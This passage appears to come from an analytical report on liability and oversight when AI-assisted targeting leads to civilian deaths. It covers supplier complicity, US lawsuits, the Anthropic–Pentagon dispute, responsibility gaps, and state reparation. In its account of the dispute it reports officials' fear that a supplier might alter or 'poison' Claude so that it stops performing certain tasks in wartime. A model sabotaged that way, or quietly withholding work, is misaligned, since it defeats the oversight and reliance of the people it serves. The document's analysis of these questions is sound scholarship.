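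Under Article 25(3)(c) of the Rome Statute, an accomplice must act "for the purpose of facilitating" the crime, which is a stricter test than the one in customary law. Suppose a dealer sells rifles to a militia only for the money, knowing that it is massacring villagers. He is an accomplice under customary law, but at the ICC he could argue that his purpose was profit. Some lawyers think judges should infer the purpose from such knowledge, but the court has not settled the point for commercial suppliers. A prosecutor could also use Article 25(3)(d), which covers intentional contributions to a crime by a group with a common purpose. A supplier who makes such a contribution need only know that the group intends to commit the crime.

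Complicity, like command responsibility, requires that somebody else committed or attempted a crime. Nobody did in the bakery case, so the engineer had no crime to assist, however careless the work was. Scharf and Bazzy's "digital co-perpetrators" face the same obstacle as their "digital subordinates", because a program cannot commit a crime. Complicity therefore matters mainly when the people using the software acted knowingly.

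### Does the help have to be aimed at the crime?

Targeting software has lawful uses, and a supplier will say it sold the software for those uses. Momčilo Perišić, the chief of the Yugoslav army's general staff, made a similar argument about the weapons and officers he had sent to the Bosnian Serb army. Trial judges sentenced him to 27 years in 2011, largely for aiding that army's crimes in Sarajevo and Srebrenica. The appeals chamber acquitted him in February 2013. It held that an accomplice's help must be "specifically directed" at the crimes, and that this must be specifically proved when the accused was far from them. Perišić had helped the army fight a war, which it could have done without committing crimes.

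Seven months later the Special Court for Sierra Leone found no requirement of specific direction in customary law. It upheld a 50-year sentence for Charles Taylor, who as president of Liberia had armed rebels in Sierra Leone. In January 2014 the Yugoslavia tribunal's own appeals chamber agreed, and said in *Šainović*, a case about crimes in Kosovo, that *Perišić* had misstated the law. Perišić's acquittal stood, but the tribunal's later judgments followed *Šainović*.

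The rule in *Perišić* would protect almost every supplier of targeting software, because hardly any customer uses such software only for crimes. The judges reasonably worried that, without some limit, any official who arms an ally knowing that a few of its soldiers commit crimes might become an accomplice. But if a company knows that 10 of its customer's 1,000 strikes were deliberate attacks on civilians, and keeps supplying the lists that make more such attacks possible, the 990 lawful strikes should not excuse it.

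### An analyst, a labeller, an engineer and an executive

Suppose that in April a force's commanders start approving strikes on people they know are civilians, because they have a quota to fill. They take the names from a list that software produced.

An intelligence analyst hears on an intercepted call that one of the men is a baker, but forwards his name anyway, knowing the commanders will have him killed. This meets the customary test for accomplice liability because the analyst knowingly gives help that has a substantial effect on the killing. Under the Rome Statute's purpose requirement, the analyst might argue that the only aim was to avoid trouble with a superior. A colleague who honestly believed the software's score is not an accomplice, even though the colleague's approval led just as directly to a death.

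The data labeller drew boxes around lorries two years earlier, for a subcontractor that never named its customer. Thousands of other people did the same work, and the model would have been much the same without this labeller. There is no case against the labeller, because the work had so small an effect and the labeller did not know about the crimes. It would be different if a supervisor had told the labeller to mark bread queues as groups of fighters and explained why.

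The engineer's contribution is much larger. Suppose that in January the engineer moved the threshold from the original setting in the earlier table to the loose one, for a list that analysts were going to investigate name by name. The killings in April do not make that change a crime. Suppose instead that in May a commander asks for the loose setting to fill the quota. The engineer replies that 95% of the new names will be civilians, and the commander says to go ahead and that nobody will check them. The engineer now knows what the list contains, what it is for and that the commander knows too, and could hardly claim ignorance. A prosecutor would still have to prove that the resulting strikes were crimes.

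The executive never sees a name. In June, after reports of civilian deaths, the executive renews the force's contract. The renewal cannot have assisted the killings in April and May, because help given afterwards counts only if the helper promised it beforehand, but it can assist the killings in July. Liability for the July killings then depends largely on what the executive learned from the reports. Knowing that civilians had died would not be enough, since lawful attacks also kill civilians, but the executive would know of the crimes from a credible account of commanders knowingly approving civilians as targets to meet a quota. An executive who had read that account would have a weaker defence under customary law than the analyst who trusted a score, despite being much further from the strikes.

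Such timing is especially important for software because a company that sells a subscription usually keeps providing updates, servers and engineers, whereas a chemical supplier loses control of its product on delivery. The software company gives new help each month, and by then it may know more about the customer than it did when it signed the contract.

### Poison gas, chemicals and cement

Courts have convicted suppliers before. In 1946 a British military court in Hamburg tried three men from Tesch & Stabenow, a firm that had supplied the pesticide Zyklon B to Auschwitz. The owner, Bruno Tesch, said he thought the camps were using it against vermin. A former bookkeeper testified to reading a travel report in which Tesch described recommending the gas for killing people. The court sentenced Tesch to death, along with his deputy Karl Weinbacher, who ran the firm during Tesch's long absences.

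The court acquitted the third man, Joachim Drosihn, a technician. The judge advocate, who advised it on the law, had said that even if Drosihn knew about the killings, he was not guilty unless he could have influenced or prevented the supply. By that reasoning, an engineer who finds out about a customer's crimes but has no say over the product or the contract is in a much better legal position than the executive.

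Frans van Anraat, a Dutch trader, sold Iraq more than 1,100 tonnes of thiodiglycol in the 1980s. Textile makers use the chemical in dyeing, and he said he had assumed that Iraq did too. Iraq made it into mustard gas and used the gas on Iranians and Kurds. Dutch courts convicted him of complicity in war crimes, and after the last appeal in 2009 his sentence was 16 and a half years. They acquitted him of complicity in genocide for the same sales because the prosecution had not proved that he knew of a plan to destroy the Kurds.

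Lafarge, a French cement company, is a more recent example. It paid nearly €5.6 million to armed groups in Syria, including the Islamic State, in 2013 and 2014 to keep its plant there running, according to Global Cement's *Lafarge to appeal conviction for financing terrorist groups in Syria*. On 13 April 2026 a Paris court convicted Lafarge of financing terrorism and breaking international sanctions. The two fines, €1.125 million and €4.57 million, add up to slightly more than it had paid the groups. The former chief executive, Bruno Lafont, was sentenced to six years in prison, and Christian Herrault, who had overseen the Syrian operations, to five. Lafarge and eight co-defendants have appealed, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Lafarge and former CEO appeal conviction for financing armed groups in Syria* (2026).

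According to *War and business*, an article on the site Justice Info, French judges are still investigating Lafarge for complicity in crimes against humanity, which that verdict did not cover. The difference matters to victims because the trial court refused to compensate Lafarge's former employees, reasoning that individuals cannot be victims of terrorism financing, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *An unprecedented verdict*.

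In 2021, France's highest criminal court allowed the complicity charge to proceed. It held that a company can be an accomplice if it knowingly pays millions to an organisation with an exclusively criminal purpose, even if the company only wants to stay in business. A supplier to an ordinary army could argue that its case is different because an army does many lawful things. But its commercial motive would not be a defence, so it would have to argue about what it knew.

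### Suing a supplier in the United States

Many of the companies that make targeting software are American, so victims might sue in American courts. For decades foreigners brought human rights claims there under the Alien Tort Statute, a 1789 law about violations of "the law of nations". The U.S. Supreme Court almost ended such claims in *Cisco Systems, Inc. v. Doe* (2026).

Practitioners of Falun Gong, a religious movement that China suppresses, sued the technology company Cisco. They said Cisco had aided torture, arbitrary detention and killings by developing surveillance technology that the Chinese authorities used to identify and arrest them. If that is true, Cisco contributed upstream, much as the supplier of a target list does. A trial judge dismissed the claim in 2014 and an appeals court revived it in 2023. On 23 June 2026 the U.S. Supreme Court ruled that judges may not create new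 claims for violations of international law under the statute, so nobody can be liable under it for aiding such violations.

The court also rejected a claim against two Cisco executives under the Torture Victim Protection Act, which makes a person liable for "subjecting" somebody to torture but does not mention aiding and abetting. The votes were six to three on the first question and eight to one on this one, according to FBT Gibbons' *Supreme Court Closes the Door on Alien Tort Claims*. The court reasoned that Congress should decide who may sue, particularly when a case could affect foreign relations. It did not decide whether Cisco had helped to persecute anyone.

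Other companies soon cited the ruling. In 2024, a jury had awarded three former prisoners $42 million against CACI, a contractor that provided interrogators at Abu Ghraib prison in Iraq. CACI (2026) argued on appeal in July 2026 that, after *Cisco*, the statute covers at most piracy and offences against ambassadors and safe conducts.

The bakery family could instead bring an ordinary claim for negligence or a defective product, alleging, for example, that the supplier designed a map that hid the age of its records. The supplier would first invoke the government contractor defence, which the Supreme Court created in *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988) after a Marine drowned in a helicopter whose escape hatch opened outwards against the water. The defence protects a supplier if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the product met them, and the supplier warned the government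 of any dangers it knew about and the government did not.

This defence applies more easily to a hatch than to a learned model, because nobody specified the model's mistakes. If officials approved a map without dates after the supplier frankly warned them, the supplier would probably be safe. The defence would fail if the contract required dates and the supplier left them out, or if its engineers knew that users were mistaking old records for new ones and told nobody.

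Combat immunity is harder to overcome. Congress has barred claims against the government that arise from the armed forces' wartime combatant activities, and some courts have extended this protection to contractors. Relatives of people killed on Iran Air Flight 655 sued the United States and the makers of the Vincennes's Aegis system. A federal appeals court rejected their claims in 1992, in *Koohi v. United States*. It reasoned that the armed forces owe no duty of care to the people they attack in an authorised operation, even by mistake, and that letting relatives sue the manufacturers would impose that duty indirectly. The bakery family would face the same argument. Courts have disagreed about how far the protection covers contractors who broke the military's instructions.

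The family would also need evidence, and the government can ask a court to withhold anything that would reveal state secrets. In 2010 this ended a case against Jeppesen, a Boeing subsidiary that five men accused of planning the flights on which the CIA took them to be tortured. Although Jeppesen's alleged role was only logistical, the appeals court dismissed the suit six to five without deciding whether the allegations were true. In a case about a target list, the threshold, the test results and the log of who approved what would probably all be classified.

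Suing the analyst would not avoid these problems. Federal employees are generally immune from negligence claims over their work, so the United States would replace the analyst as defendant. It would then rely on its own immunities, including one for injuries suffered abroad.

### Can a supplier control its customer by contract?

A company worried about how its product might be used can write limits into the contract. Anthropic did this with the Pentagon, and the dispute that followed shows how much such limits can achieve. The most detailed public account is the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California.

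American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's usage policy for military work allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to replace all its restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses". The company gave up most of the restrictions but kept those two bans.

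Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law does not address. He accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions, and offered to help it move to another supplier. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth replied that the Pentagon needed the models for every lawful purpose, and accused the company of wanting "veto power" over operations. Emil Michael, one of his under secretaries, said that Anthropic's leaders had expected officers to call the company in real time if they needed an exception. He also warned that Anthropic might alter Claude's behaviour during a war.

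Hegseth gave Anthropic until 27 February 2026 to agree. The company refused, and that day President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products, giving the Pentagon up to six months to phase them out. Hegseth then declared Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might sabotage or spy on government systems, and told military contractors to stop doing business with it.

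Two courts, applying different laws, have reached opposite results on the US government's actions against Anthropic. In August, Judge Rita Lin in California held that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its public criticism. The undisputed evidence showed that Anthropic could not access, alter or switch off a model once the Pentagon had installed it. By August, the government was arguing only that a future version might be "poisoned". On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a separate designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk. *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the majority thought the Pentagon had reasonable grounds to fear that Anthropic might redesign Claude to stop it performing some national security tasks.

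The September ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude and barring it from defence work. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Anthropic argues that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has overturned three major rulings that favoured the government since 2018.

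### What the dispute leaves open

The two sides were not arguing about decision support. Neither of Anthropic's bans clearly applies to a program that nominates the bakery for a commander to approve, because the program is not an autonomous weapon and the family upstairs is not American. The Iran campaign began the day after the deadline, and according to press reports Claude suggested targets in it. In *Beyond Anthropic's Red Line*, Villar objects that a ban on autonomous weapons treats human approval as the main safeguard, although the person approving may be unable to judge the target. She accepts software that presents information for people to assess, but not software that generates target profiles, because she thinks its users lose the context they need. Her objection to such software is fair where analysts have neither other sources nor time to read them, but it goes too far where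 they have both.

Even a broader ban might have achieved little. Judge Lin found that the policy was "a purely contractual limit" that Anthropic could not enforce technically, and that the company could not directly see how the military used Claude. Anthropic would probably have learned of a forbidden use through news reports.

A supplier that cannot see what its customer does rarely has the knowledge required for complicity. A careful supplier would have to ask questions to find out whether it was assisting crimes, but asking can make the customer distrust it. One of the Pentagon's stated grounds for distrusting Anthropic was that an executive had asked another contractor about Claude's use in an operation, although Amodei later confirmed that the company had no objection to it.

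The Pentagon's objection still has merit. Officers cannot wait for a company's permission during a battle, and voters cannot remove a chief executive who sets the wrong limits. But a promise to use software only lawfully adds little protection against upstream errors, because a commander can act on such an error while believing the attack is lawful, as the one who bombed the bakery did.

### Telling suppliers what the law requires

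The government can avoid some of these conflicts by stating its legal requirements before anyone builds the software. *The military use of AI and the law of armed conflict* (Sari and Evans, 2026) makes this case for Britain, which is spending more than £1 billion on a "Digital Targeting Web" to link sensors with weapons. Companies develop much of the country's military AI on their own initiative, and the law of armed conflict does not require their products to comply with it. The Ministry of Defence must comply, so it may have to choose between an expensive redesign and a system it cannot lawfully use.

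The ministry has given suppliers little help. Its main guidance on military AI has almost 50 paragraphs on ethics and three on law. Sari and Evans want the ministry to treat ethics and law separately, work out what its legal obligations require, and give companies detailed expectations early in development. Working out the legal requirements is the hardest of these tasks, because much of the law is deliberately general and states disagree about what it means. An engineer cannot program a duty to do "everything feasible", but a ministry could turn that duty into a requirement that the map show the date and source of every record, which an engineer can build and an inspector can check.

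Written requirements would also make liability clearer. A supplier that met them and disclosed the remaining dangers would have a good contractor defence in an American court, while one that ignored them would not. If the contract also specified that officers would use the list to choose whom to kill, the supplier's managers could not later claim they had thought the list was for research.

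## Who answers when no individual is at fault?

A supplier can meet every written requirement, disclose the remaining dangers and still deliver software that labels a bakery an arms store. If the analyst and the commander make every reasonable check but miss the mistake, and the bakery is attacked, there is nobody to prosecute and probably nobody for the victims' families to sue. Philosophers disagree about whether anyone is morally to blame. Under international law, the state can still owe reparation even if none of its officers deserves punishment.

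### The responsibility gap, premise by premise

*The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) starts from the usual condition that responsibility requires control and knowledge. If an ordinary machine behaves as its operating manual describes, the operator has control and answers for the result. Otherwise, the manufacturer is responsible.

Matthias argues that this arrangement fails for machines that keep learning after delivery. In one of his examples, a lift adapts to the traffic in an office tower and one day keeps an executive waiting for half an hour on the 34th floor, making him miss an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted this because the lift had since changed its own settings, and the operator never chose those settings, so neither had enough control to be responsible. Matthias does not expect society to give up such machines, so he concludes that nobody will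 be responsible for some of the harms they cause.

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer robots*, applies similar reasoning to a robot aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who are surrendering. Its programmers are not responsible if they warned the buyer that it might attack the wrong people, or if it has learned to act in ways they could not foresee. The commander is not responsible for a choice the machine made for itself. Holding the machine responsible makes no sense unless somebody could punish it. Sparrow adds the moral premise that in a just war it must be possible to hold someone responsible for each death. He accepts that accidents happen, but he thinks an army must not use a weapon that typically leaves nobody responsible.

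### What changes when a person approves each strike

Sparrow expected human approval to avoid the problem for a while, but he also noticed how it could return. A fighter pilot may see other aircraft only as icons that an AI has already marked as friend or foe, and if the AI is wrong, it is unclear whether the pilot is responsible for shooting. The analyst who sees the label "arms store" is in a similar position.

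With approval, unlike in the case of the robot aircraft, there is a person who chose this attack and could have refused. The remaining question is what that person knew or could have checked. A commander who had a free afternoon and access to a recent photograph has no excuse. One who had fifteen seconds and a file that hid the age of the record has a fairly good excuse, and we then have to look at whoever allowed only fifteen seconds or designed the file.

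Matthias considers human checking in a footnote about software that diagnoses lung cancer. An expert could verify each diagnosis and take responsibility for it, but the software is meant for places that have no expert. Armed forces do have experts, but they buy targeting software partly because it nominates targets faster than the experts can check them. Somebody decides how many more targets the software nominates than the experts can check.

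The premise about prediction is also weaker for targeting software. Nobody can foresee that a program will mislabel a particular bakery, but a force that has tested the program can estimate how many mistakes a list will contain. Matthias thinks such statistics don't help, because knowing that 97% of lifts work well doesn't rule out an error by one of them. That is true of a single error, but in the district described earlier, whoever moved the threshold from strict to loose raised the number of civilians on the list from 196 to 2,940, and can answer for the increase without knowing any of the names.

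### Many hands, and the nearest pair

A second difficulty with upstream systems is much older than AI. In 1980 the political theorist Dennis Thompson argued that so many officials contribute to a government's decisions that it is hard to say who is responsible for the results. He called this the problem of many hands.

The *Herald of Free Enterprise* ferry disaster shows how this happens. On 6 March 1987 the ship left Zeebrugge in Belgium with its bow doors open and capsized, killing 193 people. The crewman who should have closed the doors was asleep, and the officer who should have made sure they were closed thought he had seen the crewman coming. The captain could not see the doors from the bridge, and the company had dismissed requests for a warning light. A public inquiry found sloppiness at every level of the company. The manslaughter case against the company still collapsed in 1990,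 because English law then required prosecutors to identify a senior manager who was personally guilty.

Britain changed that law in 2007, so a court can now convict an organisation of manslaughter if its management was grossly negligent. A British commander whose map shows no warning is in much the same position as the ferry's captain, but the commander's employer is better protected than the ferry company would be today, because the act exempts military operations.

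Even when no individual is at fault, people often blame someone. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish observed that blame tends to fall on the operator nearest to the accident, who may have had little control over it. She calls this person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the impact of a crash to protect the people inside. By absorbing the blame, the operator instead protects the technology and the company behind it.

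In 2018 one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Arizona. The software had detected her more than five seconds earlier but kept reclassifying her, and Uber had switched off the car's built-in emergency braking. Prosecutors did not charge Uber. They charged the safety driver, who had been looking at a phone. She pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation. She was at fault, but she was not the only one. A hurried analyst could be blamed in the same way while being less at fault than she was. Bo borrows the term "forced errors" for human mistakes that earlier decisions in a system have made inevitable.

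### Blame for a pattern of mistakes

One reply to Sparrow is that his commander has no excuse. Simpson and Müller (2016), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, compare nearly autonomous weapons with child soldiers. A warlord who hands a rifle to a ten-year-old cannot plead that the child chose the victim. Giving a dangerous task to someone only nearly competent to do it is negligent, and whoever does so is responsible for what follows. Simpson and Müller would usually include senior officers and politicians among those responsible.

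Engineers and regulators handle failures that nobody can predict individually by giving every engineered system a tolerance level, which is the reliability it must achieve given its cost, its benefits and who bears the risk. The builder or the inspector is at fault if a bridge collapses under a load it should have carried, but possibly nobody is if a flood of a kind expected once in 300 years destroys it. If regulators accept hallucinations in one patient in 1,000 from a drug, a single case doesn't show whether the drug is worse than that, so they have to count cases across many patients.

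Targeting software resembles the drug. The bakery case alone does not show that the program was unfit for use, but 980 civilians in a list of 2,780 names would be strong evidence, and the people who accepted that rate would be to blame for the whole pattern. Somebody must decide what error rate to tolerate, and a force that decides this for itself in secret can call almost any rate acceptable. Unlike patients, who hope to benefit from a drug, the people on a target list bear the risk without consenting or gaining anything. Simpson and Müller regard the fair distribution of such risks as the central moral question and give public authorities the duty to regulate them.

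Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, likewise argues that the military chain of command can solve Sparrow's problem, because it already distributes responsibility among its members. *The Accountability Surface of Militaries Using Automated Technologies* proposes a practical test, which is to ask whether a technology makes it more or less likely that anyone in the organisation will answer for harm. A map that hides the age of its records fails this test even if a human approves every target.

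Someone could also agree beforehand to take responsibility. Champagne and Tonkens (2015), in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, would make this a condition of holding a prestigious office. Politicians sometimes do something similar. Lord Carrington resigned as Britain's foreign secretary in 1982 because his department had failed to foresee the invasion of the Falkland Islands. *Accountability for the Taking of Human Life with LAWS in War* also proposes imputing accountability to someone when other ways of establishing it fail.

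Such an agreement would give relatives someone to confront and a general a strong reason to care about testing. But promising to take the blame doesn't give anyone more knowledge or control, so the promise could justify a resignation or an apology, though not a prison sentence. Whoever makes it would also have to be senior enough to change the system. Otherwise the force will only have chosen in advance someone to blame for failures they had little power to prevent.

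### Do mistakes in war always escape accountability?

Responsibility gaps are common in war even when no AI is involved. Heller (2023) gives the examples of a soldier who destroys a Red Cross ambulance, believing it to be a tank, and a drone operator who kills mourners at a funeral, believing them to be Taliban fighters. Both made honest mistakes, so neither committed a war crime. Heller therefore thinks that unaccountable errors count against autonomous weapons only if the weapons make more of them than soldiers do. He expects that machines will eventually make fewer.

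Bo accepts that the gap exists but denies it is inevitable. The law mainly punishes intended harm, and governments seldom want to pursue any other kind, but people could change both the law and this reluctance. She expects the law to shift towards punishing people who fail to supervise a system. She also doubts that anyone can make Heller's comparison, since there are few statistics on human targeting errors to compare with those on AI, and since soldiers increasingly work with AI, so a mistake often has both human and machine causes.

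In his rejoinder, *The Fetishization of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, Heller (2025) answers that psychologists have studied how people decide under stress and that their findings do indicate how often soldiers will err. Bo had warned that decision support can hamper its users' autonomy. Heller replies that if it helps them identify targets more accurately, "enable" is the better word, and that only evidence can show whether it hampers or enables them more often. He is right that this is an empirical question. But he does not return to accountability, and a more accurate system can still make it harder to find out who was responsible for the remaining errors.

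Heller's test also depends on how one measures the gap. Suppose 1,000 strikes without software include 20 wrongful ones, and investigators can fairly blame somebody for five of them, so nobody answers for the other 15. With software, 1,000 strikes include only 12 wrongful ones, but nobody answers for any of them. The gap has shrunk from 15 strikes to 12, although the share of wrongful strikes for which nobody answers has risen from 75% to 100%. If the software also lets the force carry out 3,000 strikes, the gap grows to 36. Because Heller cares about consequences, he should measure the gap by the number of such strikes rather than their share, and should include all 3,000 strikes in the count.

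Heller suggests that involving many people can make it easier to hold someone responsible, because the more people take part, the more likely it is that one of them knew of the danger. In his example, an officer activates a weapon that mistakes policemen for soldiers, and only the programmer knew of this weakness. Heller would convict the programmer of aiding and abetting. But the officer made an honest mistake, and so committed no crime that the programmer could have aided.

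Knowledge can also be divided among people so that none of them knows enough to see the danger. One engineer knows that the map hides the dates of its entries, a clerk in another agency knows that the entry for the bakery is old, and the commander knows which building the crew will bomb tonight. Adding a fourth person who knows only some other fact may not help.

Matthias is still right that blame requires control and knowledge. But his premise that nobody has enough control is mostly false for upstream systems, because people choose the data, the threshold and the pace of approval, and can foresee the results in aggregate. A careful force will still make some mistakes for which nobody deserves blame, and Sparrow allows for those. His moral premise applies to a force that organises its work so that nobody can ever answer for a mistake, even if a human approves each strike.

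### Why a state can be responsible without a guilty officer

Under the International Law Commission's 2001 articles, a claimant must prove attribution and breach, but not that anyone was personally at fault unless the obligation requires it.

Attribution is usually the easier part. A state answers for what its soldiers, intelligence officers and ministries do in their official capacity, even if they exceed their authority or disobey instructions. Under Article 91 of Additional Protocol I, a party to a conflict is responsible for "all acts" by members of its armed forces and must pay compensation for violations "if the case demands". The United States has not joined the Protocol, but it is a party to the 1907 Hague Convention on land warfare, which contains almost the same rule.

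The state is responsible for the conduct of some contractors but not others. If the law empowers a company's employees to exercise governmental authority, for example by running a military prison, the state answers for them as it does for officials. It also answers for people who act on its instructions or under its direction or control. A company that writes software in its own offices and sells it to several customers normally fits neither description, so its engineer's mistake is not the state's conduct. The state is still responsible for its decision to use the software without testing it and for the analyst's decision to trust it.

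These rules remove much of the problem of many hands, because the intelligence agency's neglected database and the headquarters' hasty review are both attributed to the same state. It is less clear whether a state "knew" something that one analyst recorded in a tool nobody else consulted, as happened before Minab. Under the duty to verify targets, the record should count against the state, since it is usually feasible for a state to find information in its own files.

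A force that took every feasible precaution and still bombed the bakery may have broken no rule, in which case it owes the family nothing. Crootof calls this a built-in accountability gap, and proposed in *War Torts* (2022) that states should pay for serious harm to civilians even when the attack was lawful. That would be fairer to the family, because their loss is the same whether or not the attack was lawful. It would also give states a financial reason to reduce errors that the law currently lets them ignore. Governments have shown little interest, and the cost is one obvious reason.

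If there was a breach, the state must make full reparation. The International Law Commission lists restitution (restoring what was lost), compensation, and satisfaction (which can be an acknowledgement of the breach or a formal apology). Restitution is impossible for a death, so a family's claim will mostly concern money and an admission. Compensation also requires the close causal link described earlier.

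### Allies who share intelligence, data or software

An ally might have collected the phone records or supplied the program. Under Article 16 of the Commission's articles, a state that helps another commit a wrongful act is responsible for its help if it knew the circumstances and the act would also have been wrongful if the helping state had committed it. The Commission's commentary adds that the helper must intend to facilitate the wrongful act. Harriet Moynihan argued in a 2016 Chatham House study that knowledge or near certainty about the partner's wrongful act should satisfy the intent requirement.

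An ally that passes on a false report about the bakery in good faith does not meet this test, however serious the error. Its position changes if it keeps sending such information after receiving credible reports that its partner is using it to attack civilians deliberately. Even if no one has proved complicity, the ally may then be breaching its duty under the Geneva Conventions to "ensure respect" for their rules. The ICRC reads this as a duty to influence other states' conduct, but the United States disagrees.

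Germany's Constitutional Court has considered the duties of an ally with an even more remote role. Relatives of two men killed by an American drone in Yemen in 2012 argued that Germany had to act, because signals for such drones passed through the Ramstein air base in Germany. In July 2025 the court accepted that the state can have a duty to protect people abroad from a foreign power, but only if there is a sufficient connection with Germany and a serious danger of systematic violations of international law. It found that the relatives had not shown such a danger and dismissed their complaint.

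A state that receives an ally's information still has its own duty to verify the target. In June 2015 a Dutch F-16 bombed an Islamic State explosives factory in the Iraqi town of Hawija, setting off a much larger explosion that killed at least 70 civilians. A Dutch commission of inquiry reported in 2025 that the Netherlands had depended heavily on American intelligence and had little ability to check it. A small country could become dependent in the same way if it used an ally's targeting software without seeing the test results. Its officers might act reasonably in an attack, but their government would have chosen to fight without the means to check what they were told.

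### The duty to investigate

States must investigate suspected war crimes by their own forces and prosecute where appropriate. Such investigations can miss upstream errors, because an investigator looking for a criminal can stop after establishing that the crew and the commander made an honest mistake. Guidelines that the ICRC and the Geneva Academy published in 2019 therefore recommend also investigating violations that are not crimes. Even an investigator who found no culprit could then conclude that a state had failed to verify a target.

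Human rights law can require more. The European Court of Human Rights expects an investigation into a killing by the state to be independent, prompt and able to establish what happened, and to involve the victim's relatives as far as their interests require. The Court has no authority over the United States, which also denies that its main human rights treaty obligations apply outside its territory.

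Even this standard has limits. Abdul Hanan, whose sons aged eight and twelve were killed in the German-ordered air strike near Kunduz, complained that Germany had not investigated properly. In 2021 the European Court held unanimously that the investigation had been adequate. The court did not decide whether the strike itself had been lawful.

### Why families seldom receive reparation

Reparation under international law is mainly a matter between states. The bakery family would normally need its own government to bring the claim, and that government might be an enemy or ally of the state responsible, or might itself have stored weapons next door. If the family sued at home, the foreign state could invoke immunity. The International Court of Justice ruled in 2012 that this immunity applies even to grave violations, finding that Italy had breached Germany's immunity by letting Italian courts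 hear claims over Nazi war crimes.

Claimants who sue in the courts of the state that dropped the bomb avoid that immunity but face others, including several under American law, described in the previous section. In 2016 Germany's highest civil court rejected the Kunduz relatives' claims for damages, holding that German law on official liability did not cover combat operations abroad.

A court claim also requires a known defendant. The Dutch government did not publicly acknowledge that its aircraft had bombed Hawija until 2019, more than four years after the strike. Until then, survivors knew only that the plane belonged to a large coalition. If the error occurred upstream, relatives who learn whose aircraft it was may still be unable to find out what information its crew received or which system supplied it.

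Governments can compensate people despite these obstacles if they want to, or if others force them. After the 1991 Gulf War, the United Nations took a share of Iraq's oil revenue and used it to pay about $52 billion to victims of Iraq's invasion of Kuwait. Iraq had lost the war, and the Security Council had agreed that it was liable. States that have won, or that hold a veto in the Council, rarely face such pressure to pay.

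More often a government offers a voluntary payment without admitting that it broke the law. Germany gave the Kunduz families $5,000 each. The United States paid $61.8 million to the families of the Iranians killed on Iran Air Flight 655, but only in 1996, as part of a settlement of Iran's case at the International Court of Justice. Iran had based that case partly on a treaty that ended in 2019, so a similar case over Minab would be harder to bring.

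Voluntary payments can reach a family quickly, and nobody has to prove which person or program made the mistake. But the government decides who receives one and how much, and it can pay nothing. Congress authorised up to $3 million for such payments in 2020, and the Pentagon reported making none that year.

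## What oversight do upstream systems need?

Paying the bakery family, if that ever happens, would not prevent another false label. Armed forces could catch many of the failures described so far before a strike and keep others from recurring. The table matches eight safeguards to the failures they address.

| Safeguard | Failure it addresses | Cost in speed | Who could enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|
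| Expiry dates that block old data | A school still listed as a naval building | About half an hour per expired entry | The defence ministry, by building the block into the software |
| Links between databases | An analyst's note that never reaches the target list | Months of engineering, then a check of each mismatch | The agencies that own the databases, and government auditors |
| A record of who or what added each target | Nobody can say whether AI was involved | Almost none once it is automatic | The ministry, through its contracts |
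| Testing in local conditions | A detector that works in one district and fails in the next | Days or weeks before first use and after each change | A test office that does not answer to the buyer |
| A limit on targets per reviewer | Approval in 20 seconds | More staff or fewer strikes | The commander, with inspectors checking the log |
| Independent second review | A mistake that the first reviewer shares with the software | About twice the review time | A headquarters outside the unit that wants the strike |
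| A pause after grave civilian harm | The same fault killing more people | Days or weeks for the affected targets | The legislature, by statute |
| Public reporting | Error rates that nobody outside can challenge | None before a strike | The legislature |

### Old records and missing links

If CNN's sources are right, the databases flagged the Minab record as needing an update and commanders went ahead anyway. An expiry date would have been harder to ignore, because the software would have held the school back as a target until somebody supplied newer evidence or signed an exception. In the earlier batch of 100 nominations, analysts spent a total of ten hours checking the 20 old entries.

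An entry's expiry period must run from the latest independent evidence about the building. If it runs from the latest review, a reviewer can renew an old entry just by rereading and approving it. Reviewers repeatedly revalidated the entry for the Minab school.

The usual American check depends on somebody noticing a problem. As Albergotti describes it, reviewers look over targets in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike and request a computer comparison of satellite images for any that seem odd. A wrong entry that looks ordinary never gets that comparison. If entries had an expiry date, every old entry would get the comparison, including those that look ordinary.

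Investigators saw the analyst's missed note and the unconnected systems as the two central failures at Minab, according to the press report summarised by The Decoder. Linking databases would address both, but links can also spread errors. If three databases copy the label "arms store" from one old report, a map that combines them will appear to show three sources in agreement. Each copy therefore has to record the original source and its date.

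A log of each target's history would have let Central Command say whether AI had helped to select the strike that killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi. A useful log would record the software version, the threshold, the sources and their dates, what the reviewer's screen showed, and how long the entry stayed open. Software can save all of this without delaying anyone. Commanders may still dislike such a log, because if it shows that reviewers spent 20 seconds on each name, it is evidence against whoever set that pace. Several bills before the US Senate would require such records, but Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) finds that they give little guidance on what the records must contain.

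### Testing, workload and second opinions

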